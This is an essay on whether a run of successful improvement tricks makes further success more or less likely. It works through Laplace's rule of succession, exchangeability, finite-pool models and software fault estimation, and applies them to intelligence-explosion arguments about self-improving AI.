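# Whether past success of self-improvement tricks is evidence against their future success

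## The question and the two ways of reading it

A programmer has made five changes to a slow program, and it ran faster after each one. Should we expect a sixth change to speed it up again? The record suggests that the programmer is skilled or that the code is full of waste. It could also mean that most of the waste is gone. The record would be irrelevant if the sixth change had too little in common with the first five.

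Anyone who improves a way of working through a series of separate changes faces the same problem, whether they are a student collecting study techniques, a laboratory refining its methods or an AI system editing its own code. An *improvement trick* is a change to a method of reasoning, an algorithm or a research practice that is meant to make it perform better. The trick succeeds if performance improves by at least a margin set in advance. The margin matters because measurements are noisy. A program's running time varies a little from run to run, so with a margin of zero, about half of all useless changes would count as successes.

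Write $X_n = 1$ if the $n$th trick succeeds and $X_n = 0$ if it fails. Holding the earlier record fixed, a sequence of tricks is *inductive* at that point if a success makes the next success more likely than a failure would have:

$$P(X_{n+1}=1 \mid X_n=1) > P(X_{n+1}=1 \mid X_n=0)$$

If the two sides are equal, the sequence is *independent*. If the inequality is reversed, so that a success makes the next success less likely than a failure would, the sequence is *anti-inductive*. These probabilities depend on what the observer knows. Tosses of a bent coin are inductive for a stranger, who learns about the bend from each toss, but independent for the person who bent the coin and measured its bias.

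### Two questions about one record

The inequality is an answer to the *evidence question*, which is whether the next attempt is more likely to succeed after a success than after a failure. The *trend question* is whether later attempts succeed less often, or gain less, than earlier ones. The two sound alike, and most of the confusion about track records comes from using the answer to one as the answer to the other.

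Some invented numbers show how far apart they can lie. Suppose the programmer inherited the code and cannot tell whether its previous owner was careless or careful, and gives the two even odds. In careless code the first trick works with probability 90%, the second with 80%, the third with 70% and so on down, because the programmer tries the most promising ideas first. In careful code the chances are 30%, 20%, 10% and then zero. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives these forecasts:

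| Attempt | Chance as judged before any attempt | Chance after nothing but successes | Chance if the latest attempt had failed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | – | – |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 28% |
| 3 | 40% | 65% | 36% |
| 4 | 30% | 59% | 48% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 49% |
| 6 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The second column addresses the trend question and shows that the tricks are running out. The last two columns address the evidence question. A success on the first attempt is strong evidence that the second will succeed, because it suggests careless code with plenty left to fix. Each later success is weaker evidence about the next attempt. By the fifth, the programmer already knows the code was careless, so the result doesn't change the estimate for the sixth. A success never counts against the next attempt, but the sixth trick still has only a 40% chance of working, so the programmer should turn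 the bet down.

Laplace's *rule of succession*, the classical formula for such cases, gives the chance of another success after $s$ successes in $n$ trials as $(s+1)/(n+2)$. For five successes in five trials, that is six-sevenths, or about 86%. But the rule assumes that the success rate is unknown but constant, and the programmer's success rate isn't constant.

The opposite combination is just as easy to construct. Suppose the program is slow for exactly one reason, either a clumsy database query or a missing cache, and the two are equally likely. Before the programmer tries either fix, the first and second attempts each have a 50% chance of working, so the trend is flat. But the second fix will work if and only if the first fails, which makes the sequence as anti-inductive as possible.

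So it is a mistake to infer from shrinking gains that each success is evidence against future success, or to infer that the old rate will continue because each success is encouraging. The answer to the trend question also depends on the unit. If each of five changes halves a running time that began at 100 seconds, the savings are 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and about 3 seconds, so the gains shrink when measured in seconds but stay constant as a ratio.

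### Where the word comes from

The term "anti-inductive" entered this discussion from finance. In the blog post *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times out of nine. The rule of succession gives a probability of ten-elevenths that the next flip will also be heads. Yudkowsky wrote that this answer suits an ordinary scientist but loses money in a market. He argued that if everyone else saw the nine heads too, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty, because traders who exploit a known pattern gradually eliminate it. One reader objected that beliefs can change the price of a bet on a coin but not the coin's bias. Yudkowsky added a postscript saying that the coin was a humorous exaggeration, in which heads stood for an above-market return.

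Taken literally, the example does not fit the statistical definition. An anti-inductive coin would favour tails after nine heads, but a coin that goes back to fifty-fifty is just independent. Yudkowsky's point was about what happens to a regularity once enough people have learned it, and he acknowledged in the post that the term was not standard.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the word further from markets. Alexander's *The Influenza Of Evil* (2015) calls something anti-inductive if it "fights back against your attempts to understand it". In a job interview, for example, if word gets round that experience in tropical medicine impresses interviewers, candidates acquire some, and soon it impresses nobody. Alexander's *Conversation Deliberately Skirts The Border Of Incomprehensibility* (2017) applies the word to small talk. Once everyone can read a hint, the speaker can no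 longer deny having dropped it, so people need new and slightly more obscure hints. Usage has stayed loose, and guests on the same episode of Narratives Podcast, *Anti-Inductivity with Suspended Reason, Quinn Lewandowski and Crispy Chicken* (2021), defined the word differently. One called a game anti-inductive if a helpful move leaks information that improves other people's strategies, and said that a fellow guest's definition was significantly different.

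In these examples, the sequence is anti-inductive because an opponent is learning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post extended this explanation to bacteria, which become resistant to the antibiotics that work on them. But a sequence can also be anti-inductive without an opponent. The program with a single fault did not react to the programmer, yet success with one fix ruled out success with the other. The statistical definition is more useful for improvement tricks because it does not specify a cause, and code and laboratory methods mostly do not have rivals watching them.

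A more harmful ambiguity is that "anti-inductive" can describe either a process whose successes make further success less likely or a person's tendency to expect the reverse of whatever has happened so far. The online essay *What if human reasoning is anti-inductive?* uses the word in roughly the second sense, for a kind of belief updating, perception and learning. A gambler who thinks tails is due after ten heads has this tendency, though it doesn't help predict coin tosses. Philosophers call it counter-induction when someone adopts it as a general policy. People can also reason about an anti-inductive process without this tendency. A programmer who has watched many slow programs turn out to have a single fault can learn, by ordinary induction, that one successful fix usually means there is nothing left to find.

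### Machines that design better machines

The problem matters most when the thing being improved also does the improving. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

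The argument assumes that the design step can repeat, with one system building a second and the second a third, as Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had allowed that the repetition might stop because machine intelligence may have a ceiling, though he bet against one at better than even odds. He also scorned scientists there who had ruled out intelligent machines by what he called "primitive scientific induction". He was right that they had misused the record, but his "unquestionably" went too far in the other direction. If a machine can design a better machine, that establishes one more success, but not how large it will be or whether the next one will be larger or smaller.

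Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the missing quantity a name, *returns on cognitive reinvestment*: how much further ability a system gains when it spends its gains in ability on improving itself again. To introduce it Yudkowsky used the first human-made nuclear reactor to sustain itself, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The behaviour of such a pile depends on its multiplication factor $k$, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron gives rise by splitting uranium atoms. If $k$ is below one, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and a single starting neutron leads to a limited total:

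$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.9$ the total is 10, and with $k = 0.99$ it is 100. If $k$ is above one, the total has no limit and the reaction grows exponentially.

Let the neutrons stand for gains in ability, so that each gain enables the system to find another $k$ times as large. Systems with $k = 0.9$ and $k = 1.1$ both improve in every round, for ever, but the total gain approaches ten times the first gain when $k = 0.9$ and grows without limit when $k = 1.1$. Both have the same unbroken record of success, but the sizes of their gains differ. After five rounds of reinvestment, the latest gain is 0.59 times the first when $k = 0.9$ and 1.61 times the first when $k = 1.1$. The next attempt will succeed either way, so the evidence question hardly matters here, and how far the system improves depends on the trend question.

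The pile's history also shows that extrapolating a trend can mislead. Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Extrapolating from the chart would have suggested that it would level off again. Before the rod was drawn out another twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later, although the factor $k$ had reached only 1.0006. Fermi could predict the change because he knew how neutrons and uranium behave. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

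The doubling was also slow because of luck in the physics. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when short-lived fission products decay, and the pile needed these delayed neutrons to bring its multiplication factor above one. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast a self-improving system takes off likewise depends on both how large each gain is and how long it takes to feed back into research.

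Yudkowsky sorts opinions about self-improving AI by the same number: a "fizzle" if $k$ is below one, a "combustion" resembling ordinary economic growth if it is slightly above one, and an "explosion" if it is well above one and the gains return quickly. He says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy. He is right not to, because $k$ need not stay constant in a system that improves itself. It falls through *depletion*, as a limited stock of improvements is used up, usually the easiest first, and rises through *unlocking*, when one improvement makes others possible or more valuable. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a more careful model, with separate terms for the gain that returns to research, the growing difficulty of further progress and the delay before a gain returns.

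Without that separation, it is easy to mistake one trend for another. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. The paper argues that this refutes the core mechanism of Good's argument. Part of the decline arises because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. The rise in spending is better evidence, because it suggests that money and human effort produced most of the progress in those years and that the loop Good described contributed little.

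The loop could still succeed once it closed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work than the last, provided the capacity for work grows faster than the difficulty. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), every advance in AI takes more research effort than the one before, but an explosion still happens if the returns to that effort are high enough. Economists often express those returns as a parameter $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

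## How one success changes the odds of the next

### A rate that is constant but unknown

Laplace's rule of succession rests on two assumptions. Every trick has the same chance $\theta$ of working, whatever happened to the tricks before it. And the observer, who does not know $\theta$, thinks every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For any particular $\theta$ the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $\theta^n$, so the observer averages this over all the values that $\theta$ might have:

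$$P(n \text{ successes in } n \text{ trials}) = \int_0^1 \theta^n \, d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The chance that an unbroken run of $n$ successes continues is the probability of $n+1$ straight successes divided by the probability of $n$, which equals $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After nine successes in nine trials, the chance is 10/11.

On these assumptions, the sequence is inductive throughout. The forecast for the second trick starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3 if the first trick works and falls to 1/3 if it doesn't. The first result doesn't affect whether the second trick works, but it gives the observer evidence about $\theta$. The trend is flat because $\theta$ is the same for every trick. Each further success raises the forecast by less, and the tenth in a row moves it only from 10/11 to 11/12.

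The rule gives much lower odds for long runs. After $n$ successes, the chance that the next $m$ tricks all work is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, so after nine successes the chance of ten more in a row is only 1/2. The chance that every future trick will work is zero, however long the record. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces this to the second assumption, which spreads belief evenly and so gives no weight to $\theta$ being exactly 1. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving a probability of 1/2 to "it always works" and spreading the other half evenly. After nine successes, the chance that the tenth trick works is then 120/121, and the chance of ten more in a row rises from 1/2 to 21/22.

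Haldane's version suits laws of nature better than improvement tricks, since hardly anyone believes that every change to a program will speed it up. An improver might well start out believing instead that the share of tricks that work is close to one half. One family of rules allows for this by giving the chance of another success, after $s$ successes in $n$ trials, as $(s+k)/(n+2k)$, where a larger $k$ means a firmer belief that the rate is near one half. Laplace's rule is the case $k=1$. With $k=10$, nine successes in nine trials give only 19/29, or about 66%. All these rules treat a success as evidence that the next trick will work, but they give widely different chances that it will.

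Laplace's own example made the rule notorious. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that critics who quote this usually leave out the next sentence, where Laplace says the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. The calculation was for someone who knew only the count. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in England, therefore treated the rule's answers as minimums that other knowledge could only raise.

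In *Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined three cases: seeing rain three times running, killing fowls with strychnine on three occasions, and bringing people running three times with a false alarm of fire. The rule of succession puts the chance of a repetition at 4/5 in every case. That is too high for the rain and far too low for the strychnine. In the case of the alarm, the earlier successes are, in Venn's words, "a strong reason against its happening again". The rule's forecast is therefore not the minimum De Morgan took it to be, because knowing more about the alarm lowers the forecast.

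Venn rejected the rule because of such cases. They are a better reason to check its first assumption, that the chance of success is constant. That assumption fails here because people who have run to three false alarms are less willing to run to a fourth. Venn had no test for whether the rule fits a given sequence.

### Sequences in which order makes no difference

The test came from the English philosopher W. E. Johnson in 1924 and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the following decade. A sequence is *exchangeable* for an observer if the probability of a record depends only on how many successes it contains, not their order. For example, success-success-failure must be as likely as failure-success-success. The false alarms fail this test because three answered alarms followed by an ignored one are far more likely than an ignored alarm followed by three answered ones.

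Exchangeability looks like a weaker assumption than a constant success rate, because it does not mention a rate at all. De Finetti proved that for a sequence that could go on for ever the two come to the same thing. If an observer considers the attempts exchangeable however many of them there may be, then the observer's probabilities are those of somebody who believes that every attempt has the same unknown chance $\theta$ of success:

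$$P(\text{a given record with } s \text{ successes in } n) = \int_0^1 \theta^s (1-\theta)^{n-s} \, d\mu(\theta)$$

Here $\mu$ stands for the observer's beliefs about $\theta$, which can take any form. Laplace's even spread is one possibility and Haldane's is another.

The theorem settles the evidence question for all such sequences. Let $m$ be the average value of $\theta$ according to the observer's current beliefs, and $v$ the variance of those beliefs, which measures how unsure the observer is. The next attempt succeeds with chance $m$, and the next two both succeed with chance $m^2+v$, the average of $\theta^2$. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the forecast after a success, $m+v/m$. The same steps give $m-v/(1-m)$ after a failure. The gap between them is

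$$P(X_{n+1}=1 \mid X_n=1) - P(X_{n+1}=1 \mid X_n=0) = \frac{v}{m(1-m)}$$

and a variance cannot be negative. So in an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely, a success never lowers the odds of the next, whatever the observer believed at the start and whatever the record so far. It leaves the odds alone only if $v=0$, which is the position of the person who bent the coin and measured it. For Laplace's observer before the first trial, $m$ is 1/2 and $v$ is 1/12, so the gap is 1/3, as it should be. The logician Haim Gaifman derived the result for any number of kinds of outcome, and Hill and Paris (2013), in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, call it the Principle of Instantial Relevance.

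The condition that the sequence could continue indefinitely is essential. A short argument in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) makes clear why. Take $N$ attempts with the same chance of success and the same correlation $\rho$ between any two of them. After rescaling each result to have variance 1, the variance of their sum is $N+N(N-1)\rho$. That cannot be negative either, so

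$$\rho \ge -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

If every pair of attempts has the same correlation, that correlation can be as low as −1 for two attempts, but no lower than −1/19 for twenty. It cannot be negative if the number of attempts is unlimited. So in an exchangeable sequence, where the order of results doesn't affect their joint probability, one success can lower the odds of the next only if the sequence cannot continue indefinitely.

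The slow program with a single fault is the case $N=2$. Its two fixes are exchangeable, but no belief about a constant success rate makes it certain that exactly one of them will work. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (2014) shows that de Finetti's formula can still represent this case if weights are allowed to be negative. One solution puts a weight of 9/8 on each of the rates 1/3 and 2/3, and a weight of −5/8 on each of the rates 0 and 1. Nobody can hold a belief with a negative probability, so the weights can't be read in the usual way, as beliefs about the success rate.

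### A limited pool of tricks

The natural model of a sequence that has to end is a finite pool. Suppose there are $N$ candidate tricks, of which $G$ would work, and the improver tries each once in random order, like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Each success suggests that the pool started with many good tricks, but it also removes one of them. Which effect is larger depends on how much the improver already knew about $G$.

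The table gives the chance that the next trick will work after an unbroken run of successes in a pool of 20 tricks. In the second column, the improver knows that exactly 10 of the tricks work ($G = 10$). In the third, the improver is 90% sure that $G$ is 10 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all the values from 0 to 20. In the fourth, the improver considers every value of $G$ from 0 to 20 equally likely.

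| Successes so far | $G$ known to be 10 | 90% sure that $G$ is 10 | Every $G$ equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 49% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 49% | 75% |
| 3 | 41% | 49% | 80% |
| 4 | 38% | 53% | 83% |
| 5 | 33% | 61% | 86% |
| 6 | 29% | 73% | 88% |

The same five successes lower the chance that the next trick works from 1/2 to 1/3 for an improver who knows how many tricks in the pool work, and raise it to 6/7 for one who doesn't. A gambler who thinks tails is due treats coin flips as draws from a pool with a known number of heads and tails.

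In all three columns the order is random, so before the first attempt, each of the twenty attempts has an even chance of working, including the last. The second column is therefore anti-inductive, meaning that one success lowers the odds of the next, without any downward trend.

The third column is probably the most realistic. Its forecast falls to 48.6% after the first two successes and rises with every later one in the table. If 10 of the 20 tricks work, the probability that the first five tried all succeed is only 1.6%. If every $G$ is equally likely, that probability is 1/6, about ten times as high. Five successes therefore raise a 10% doubt about the pool to 53%. A comment under the blog post *priors as mathematical objects* describes the extreme case, in which an observer is unsure how somebody filled an urn. Drawing a sixth red ball rules out the possibility that the urn held five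 red and five white.

There is an exact dividing line between good news and bad. Let $p$ be the share of the pool that the improver expects to work, so that the average value of $G$ is $Np$, and let $V$ be the variance of the improver's belief about $G$. For a given $G$, the first two tricks both work with probability

$$\frac{G}{N} \times \frac{G-1}{N-1}$$

Averaging this over the possible values of $G$ requires the average of $G^2$, which is $V+N^2p^2$. Dividing the result by $p$, the chance that the first trick works, gives the forecast for the second trick after a success:

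$$P(X_2=1 \mid X_1=1) = p + \frac{V-Np(1-p)}{N(N-1)p}$$

The first success raises the forecast for the next attempt exactly when $V$ exceeds $Np(1-p)$. With 20 tricks of which half should work, the threshold is 5. If the improver knows that $G$ is 10, $V$ is 0 and the forecast falls to 9/19. If every $G$ is equally likely, $V$ is about 36.7 and the forecast rises to 2/3. For the improver with a 10% doubt, $V$ is about 3.7, just under the threshold, so the first success lowers the forecast very slightly. After each attempt the improver has to recalculate $V$ and $p$ for the remaining tricks, and with the new values a later success can raise the forecast even if the first lowered it.

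If $V$ is exactly $Np(1-p)$, the first success does not change the chance of the next. This happens when each trick in the pool works or fails independently with a known chance $p$. Yudkowsky's post *Inductive Bias* illustrates this with a monkey that fills an urn with ten balls, choosing red each time with probability 1/4. After three red balls in a row, the chance that the fourth is red is still 1/4. The post also works out the two other cases. Three reds lower the chance of a fourth from 1/2 to 2/7 if the urn is known to have started with five balls of each colour, and raise it from 1/2 to 4/5 if the share of red was first picked at random.

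The condition is easier to meet when the pool is larger. The standard deviation of the improver's belief about the share of tricks that work must exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With $p$ at one half, that is 11 percentage points for a pool of 20, 5 for a pool of 100 and 1.6 for a pool of 1,000. Hardly anyone knows to within two percentage points what share of the untried ideas in a field would work, so in a large pool a success will almost always raise the odds of the next, even though it uses up one of the good tricks. The first success can lower the odds only if the pool is small or the improver knows its contents unusually well, as with a checklist of possible faults of which exactly one is responsible.

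The forecasts in the last column match Laplace's rule, even though that rule assumes an unlimited supply of trials. The size of the pool doesn't affect the next forecast, so after five successes a pool of 20 and a pool of twenty million both give 6/7. The philosopher C. D. Broad published this result in 1918, and Zabell found that the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had already derived it in 1799. Zabell explains it by exchangeability. The finite pool and Laplace's model both make every possible number of successes in the first $n$ attempts equally likely, and two exchangeable sequences with the same probabilities for those totals have the same probabilities for every pattern of successes and failures. Pool size does affect the chance that all the remaining tricks will work, which is $(n+1)/(N+1)$. After five successes, that chance is 6/21 for a pool of 20 and almost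 zero for a pool of twenty million.

De Finetti also found a version of the rule that covers every exchangeable sequence, long or short. For an unbroken run of $n$ successes it takes a simple form. Let $R$ be the number of times more likely the observer thought it, at the outset, that $n$ of the first $n+1$ attempts would succeed than that all $n+1$ would. Then

$$P(X_{n+1}=1 \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+1+R}$$

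If an improver starts out thinking that five successes in six are as likely as six in six, then $R=1$, and the forecast after five successes is 6/7. If 10 of the 20 tricks are known to work, five in six is twelve times as likely as six in six, so $R=12$ and the forecast is 6/18, or 1/3. Zabell notes that this version covers the anti-inductive examples that Venn raised against the original. It covers pools of known composition, but not the false alarms, because the order of the results matters there and the sequence isn't exchangeable.

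An improver who has tried only a small part of a big pool can usually treat the pool as unlimited. *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* (2024) describes how the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman used the similarity between drawing with and without replacement to prove an approximate form of de Finetti's theorem for finite sequences. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* gives their error bound as $4n/N$ for $n$ attempts, each with two possible outcomes, from a pool of $N$. For the first six attempts from a pool of 1,000, some belief about a constant success rate therefore gives every possible record a probability within 2.4 percentage points of the true one. For six attempts from a pool of 20, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

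### Attempts that get harder

Improvers usually try their most promising ideas first, as the programmer with the inherited code did, so later attempts are harder. An early success followed by a late failure is then more likely than the reverse, so the attempts are not exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem no longer applies. A success was still good news about the inherited code, and the reason is easier to see in a case with only two attempts.

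Suppose that an able improver succeeds at the first attempt with chance 0.9 and at the second with chance 0.8, while a weak one has chances of 0.5 and 0.3. An employer who cannot tell which kind they have hired gives the two even odds. The first attempt then works with chance

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.70$$

and the second, as judged before either, with chance 0.55. If the first attempt works, the probability that the improver is able rises from 1/2 to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. The forecast for the second attempt becomes

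$$0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.36 \times 0.3 \approx 0.62$$

If the first attempt fails, the probability that the improver is able drops to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, and the forecast for the second attempt becomes 0.38.

The forecast falls from 0.70 for the first attempt to 0.62 for the second, but the added difficulty alone would have lowered it to 0.55. The fair comparison is always between two forecasts for the same attempt, and here the first success raised the forecast for the second attempt from 0.55 to 0.62.

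If the improver is equally likely to be either of two kinds, the covariance between the results of the two attempts is a quarter of the product of the able improver's advantages at the two attempts. Covariance measures how far the results vary together. In the example the advantages are 0.4 and 0.5, so the covariance is 0.05. It is positive whenever the same kind of improver is better at both attempts, however steeply the difficulty rises.

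The general theorem comes from the theory of examinations, in which an examiner infers ability from answers to items of varying difficulty. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) credits it to a 1986 paper by the statisticians Paul Holland and Paul Rosenbaum. The theorem assumes that a single hidden ability raises the chance of success on every item, and that answers are independent among people of equal ability. Scores on different parts of the test can then never be negatively related, even among people who gave the same answers to the rest of it. Likewise, if one hidden quality helps every improvement trick succeed, and the tricks don't otherwise affect each other, a success never lowers the odds of a later one.

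Both conditions can fail. The program with a single fault violates independence, and the other condition fails when a quality that helps at first hurts later. Suppose a bold improver begins with a sweeping rewrite, which has a 0.9 chance of working but leaves so little to gain that the second attempt has a chance of only 0.2. A cautious improver has chances of 0.5 and 0.4. If the employer thinks either improver is equally likely to be at work, the second attempt has a chance of 0.27 after a success and 0.37 after a failure. The chance is lower after a success because success suggests that the bold improver is at work.

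### What the models leave out

All these models count a trick as a success or a failure, regardless of how much it gains. A 6/7 chance of cutting a program's running time by 1% saves less time on average than a 1/3 chance of cutting it by 5%. An improver deciding whether another attempt is worth the effort therefore needs to estimate the size of the gain as well as the chance of success.

The models also assume that the record is complete. Suppose a laboratory describes nine tricks that worked, and a reader applies the rule of succession to nine successes in nine trials, which gives 10/11. If the laboratory also tried nine tricks that failed and didn't report them, the correct figure is 1/2, based on nine successes in eighteen trials. The formula needs the number of attempts, $n$, which a list of successes doesn't supply.

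The hardest choice is which past attempts to count as the same kind as the next one. The improver must make this choice before calculating the odds, and probability theory doesn't determine it. Suppose a programmer's first five tricks all stored results for reuse and all worked, while the sixth would rearrange the program's memory. If the sixth is counted as a change to this program, like the first five, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 6/7 chance of success. If it is counted as a change to memory layout, it has no record, and the rule gives 1/2.

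Nelson Goodman gave this problem its standard form with an invented colour, "grue". Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, works it out for two emeralds, each of which may be green or blue. An emerald is grue if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second. Suppose two observers start with no preference for either colour. One thinks zero, one and two green emeralds equally likely, and on finding that the first is green, raises the chance that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3. The other thinks zero, one and two grue emeralds equally likely, and after the same observation lowers that chance from 1/2 to 1/3. With three or more emeralds, the second observer's beliefs violate exchangeability for green and blue, which requires that the order of the colours not affect their probability. But as Neth notes, someone who thinks in terms of grue could demand exchangeability for grue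 instead. The usual answer appeals to background knowledge, such as that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when anyone looks at it. This answer is weaker for improvement tricks, because a trick's success often does depend on when somebody tries it.

An exchangeable forecast also misses any pattern in the order of results. If tricks alternate strictly between working and failing, an observer who follows Laplace's rule will still give the next one about a 1/2 chance of working after a hundred attempts, even though the pattern makes the result easy to predict.

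Venn considered a defence of the rule that depends on the same choice. Someone who has seen the fourth alarm fail in several series of false alarms can treat each series as a single trial, and so expect the fourth alarm to fail again. Venn objected that this justifies a different rule from the one under attack, which was supposed to apply to any succession of events. The objection is fair, and the improver still has to decide whether to count tricks or projects. Suppose a programmer has had five successes in five attempts on the present project, and has seen ten earlier projects in which the first five tricks worked and the sixth failed. The rule of succession gives the sixth trick a 6/7 chance of working if the programmer counts tricks, but only a 1/12 chance if the programmer counts projects.

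## Improvements that run out and improvements that open others

If a programmer sees five tricks work and the sixth fail in each of ten projects, they have found a pattern but not the reason for it. The most likely reason is depletion, where each fix leaves less waste to remove and the remaining waste is harder to find. Unlocking has the opposite effect, because one improvement makes others possible.

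### A compiler that compiles itself

Improvements run out fastest when a program applies one fixed method to itself. An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them faster without changing what they do. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can run it on its own source code. Yudkowsky's post *Recursion Magic* explains why this doesn't produce better and better compilers, as Good's argument might suggest. The first pass produces a compiler that runs faster but applies the same optimizations as before. When this faster compiler translates the source code again, it produces the same output in less time.

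The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes a standard procedure that builds GCC three times, first with whatever compiler the machine already has, then with the first build, and then with the second. The last two builds should be identical. If they differ, something is wrong with the compiler, so a further improvement at that stage would be a sign of a bug.

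Builders can speed up GCC further by recording how the compiler behaves while running and feeding that record back into the optimization. The speedup comes from information the earlier passes didn't have. A mailing-list thread, *Vanilla GCC 9 slower than Ubuntu GCC 9*, quotes a gain of about 7% for an old version.

Yudkowsky also considers a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization it knows, so a faster version would try more of them. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and each pass's gain is proportional to the speed of the compiler that performs it. The second pass then gives a compiler 24% faster than the original, the third 24.8%, and so on towards a limit of 25%, as in a nuclear pile with $k = 0.2$.

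Every pass succeeds if any gain counts as a success. If a pass must make the compiler at least 1% faster, the third pass fails, because raising the total speedup from 24% to 24.8% makes the compiler only 0.6% faster. Yudkowsky calls the proportionality unrealistic, and it is probably generous, since extra search time usually turns up smaller savings. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he explains that such compilers stall because, in general, feeding a process its own output achieves little if that output is flat or bounded.

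### Estimating how much is left

A compiler's author knows which optimizations it contains, but most improvers have to infer how many improvements are left from how quickly they have been finding them. Z. Jelinski and P. B. Moranda's 1972 model of software faults shows how to do this and why it is difficult.

The model assumes that a program starts with $N$ faults, that each contributes the same amount $\phi$ to the rate at which the program fails, and that programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Before the $i$th failure, $N-i+1$ faults remain, so the failure rate is

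$$\lambda_i = \phi\,(N-i+1)$$

and the average wait for that failure is $1/\lambda_i$. With 20 faults and $\phi = 0.01$ per hour, the first fault takes an average of 5 hours to appear, the eleventh 10 hours and the last 100 hours.

The programmer estimates $N$ by finding the values of $N$ and $\phi$ that make the observed waits most probable. In the model, the failure rate falls in a straight line as faults are fixed and reaches zero when none are left, so this amounts to fitting a line to the faults found so far and extending it to zero. A small error in the slope therefore causes a large error in the estimate of $N$.

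Suppose the first four faults took 10, 11, 12 and 13 hours to appear. The estimate of what remains then depends on the fifth:

| Wait for the fifth fault | Most likely number of faults left |
|---|---|
| 9 hours or less | no finite number |
| 14 hours | 9 |
| 24 hours | 2 |
| 40 hours | 0 |

Chance alone can produce differences this large. If the fifth fault takes 14 hours on average, then under the model it has a 47% chance of appearing within 9 hours and an 18% chance of taking more than 24. As with the finite pool of tricks, a quick find can be evidence that the next will come sooner than otherwise expected, even though it leaves fewer to find.

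The estimates are just as erratic on real programs. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, applied the model to failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs had collected. For one program, the estimate of $N$ was infinite for the first 150 failures. For another, the estimated number of remaining faults was zero from the 25th failure through the 38th, even though the program kept failing. Earlier work had found the estimates reliable only near the end of debugging, so they are little help to a programmer who doesn't know whether debugging is nearly done.

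Littlewood and Sofer then replaced the single best estimate with a probability distribution over the failure rate and $\phi$. This improved the predictions on every record they examined, but the predictions usually still overstated the program's reliability. They blamed the assumption that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every 10 hours on average and ten that each cause one every 100 hours. The large fault has a 50% chance of appearing first, and fixing it halves the failure rate, whereas fixing a small one first cuts the rate by only 5%. Programmers therefore tend to fix large faults early, so the failure rate drops steeply and then flattens. A straight line fitted to the steep part reaches zero too soon.

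Improvement tricks also vary in size, so people are likely to make the same error about them. An improver whose gains have shrunk sharply may conclude that no improvements are left, even though many small ones remain.

### When one gain raises the value of another

A program takes 100 seconds to run and spends 80 of them in part A and 20 in part B. The programmer finds a way to halve the time that part A takes, then another, then a third. The total falls to 60 seconds, then 40, then 30. The table shows how many times faster the program would become if the next trick halved A or B:

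| Times A has been halved | Total time | Gain from halving A next | Gain from halving B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 seconds | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 60 seconds | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 40 seconds | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 1.20 | 1.50 |

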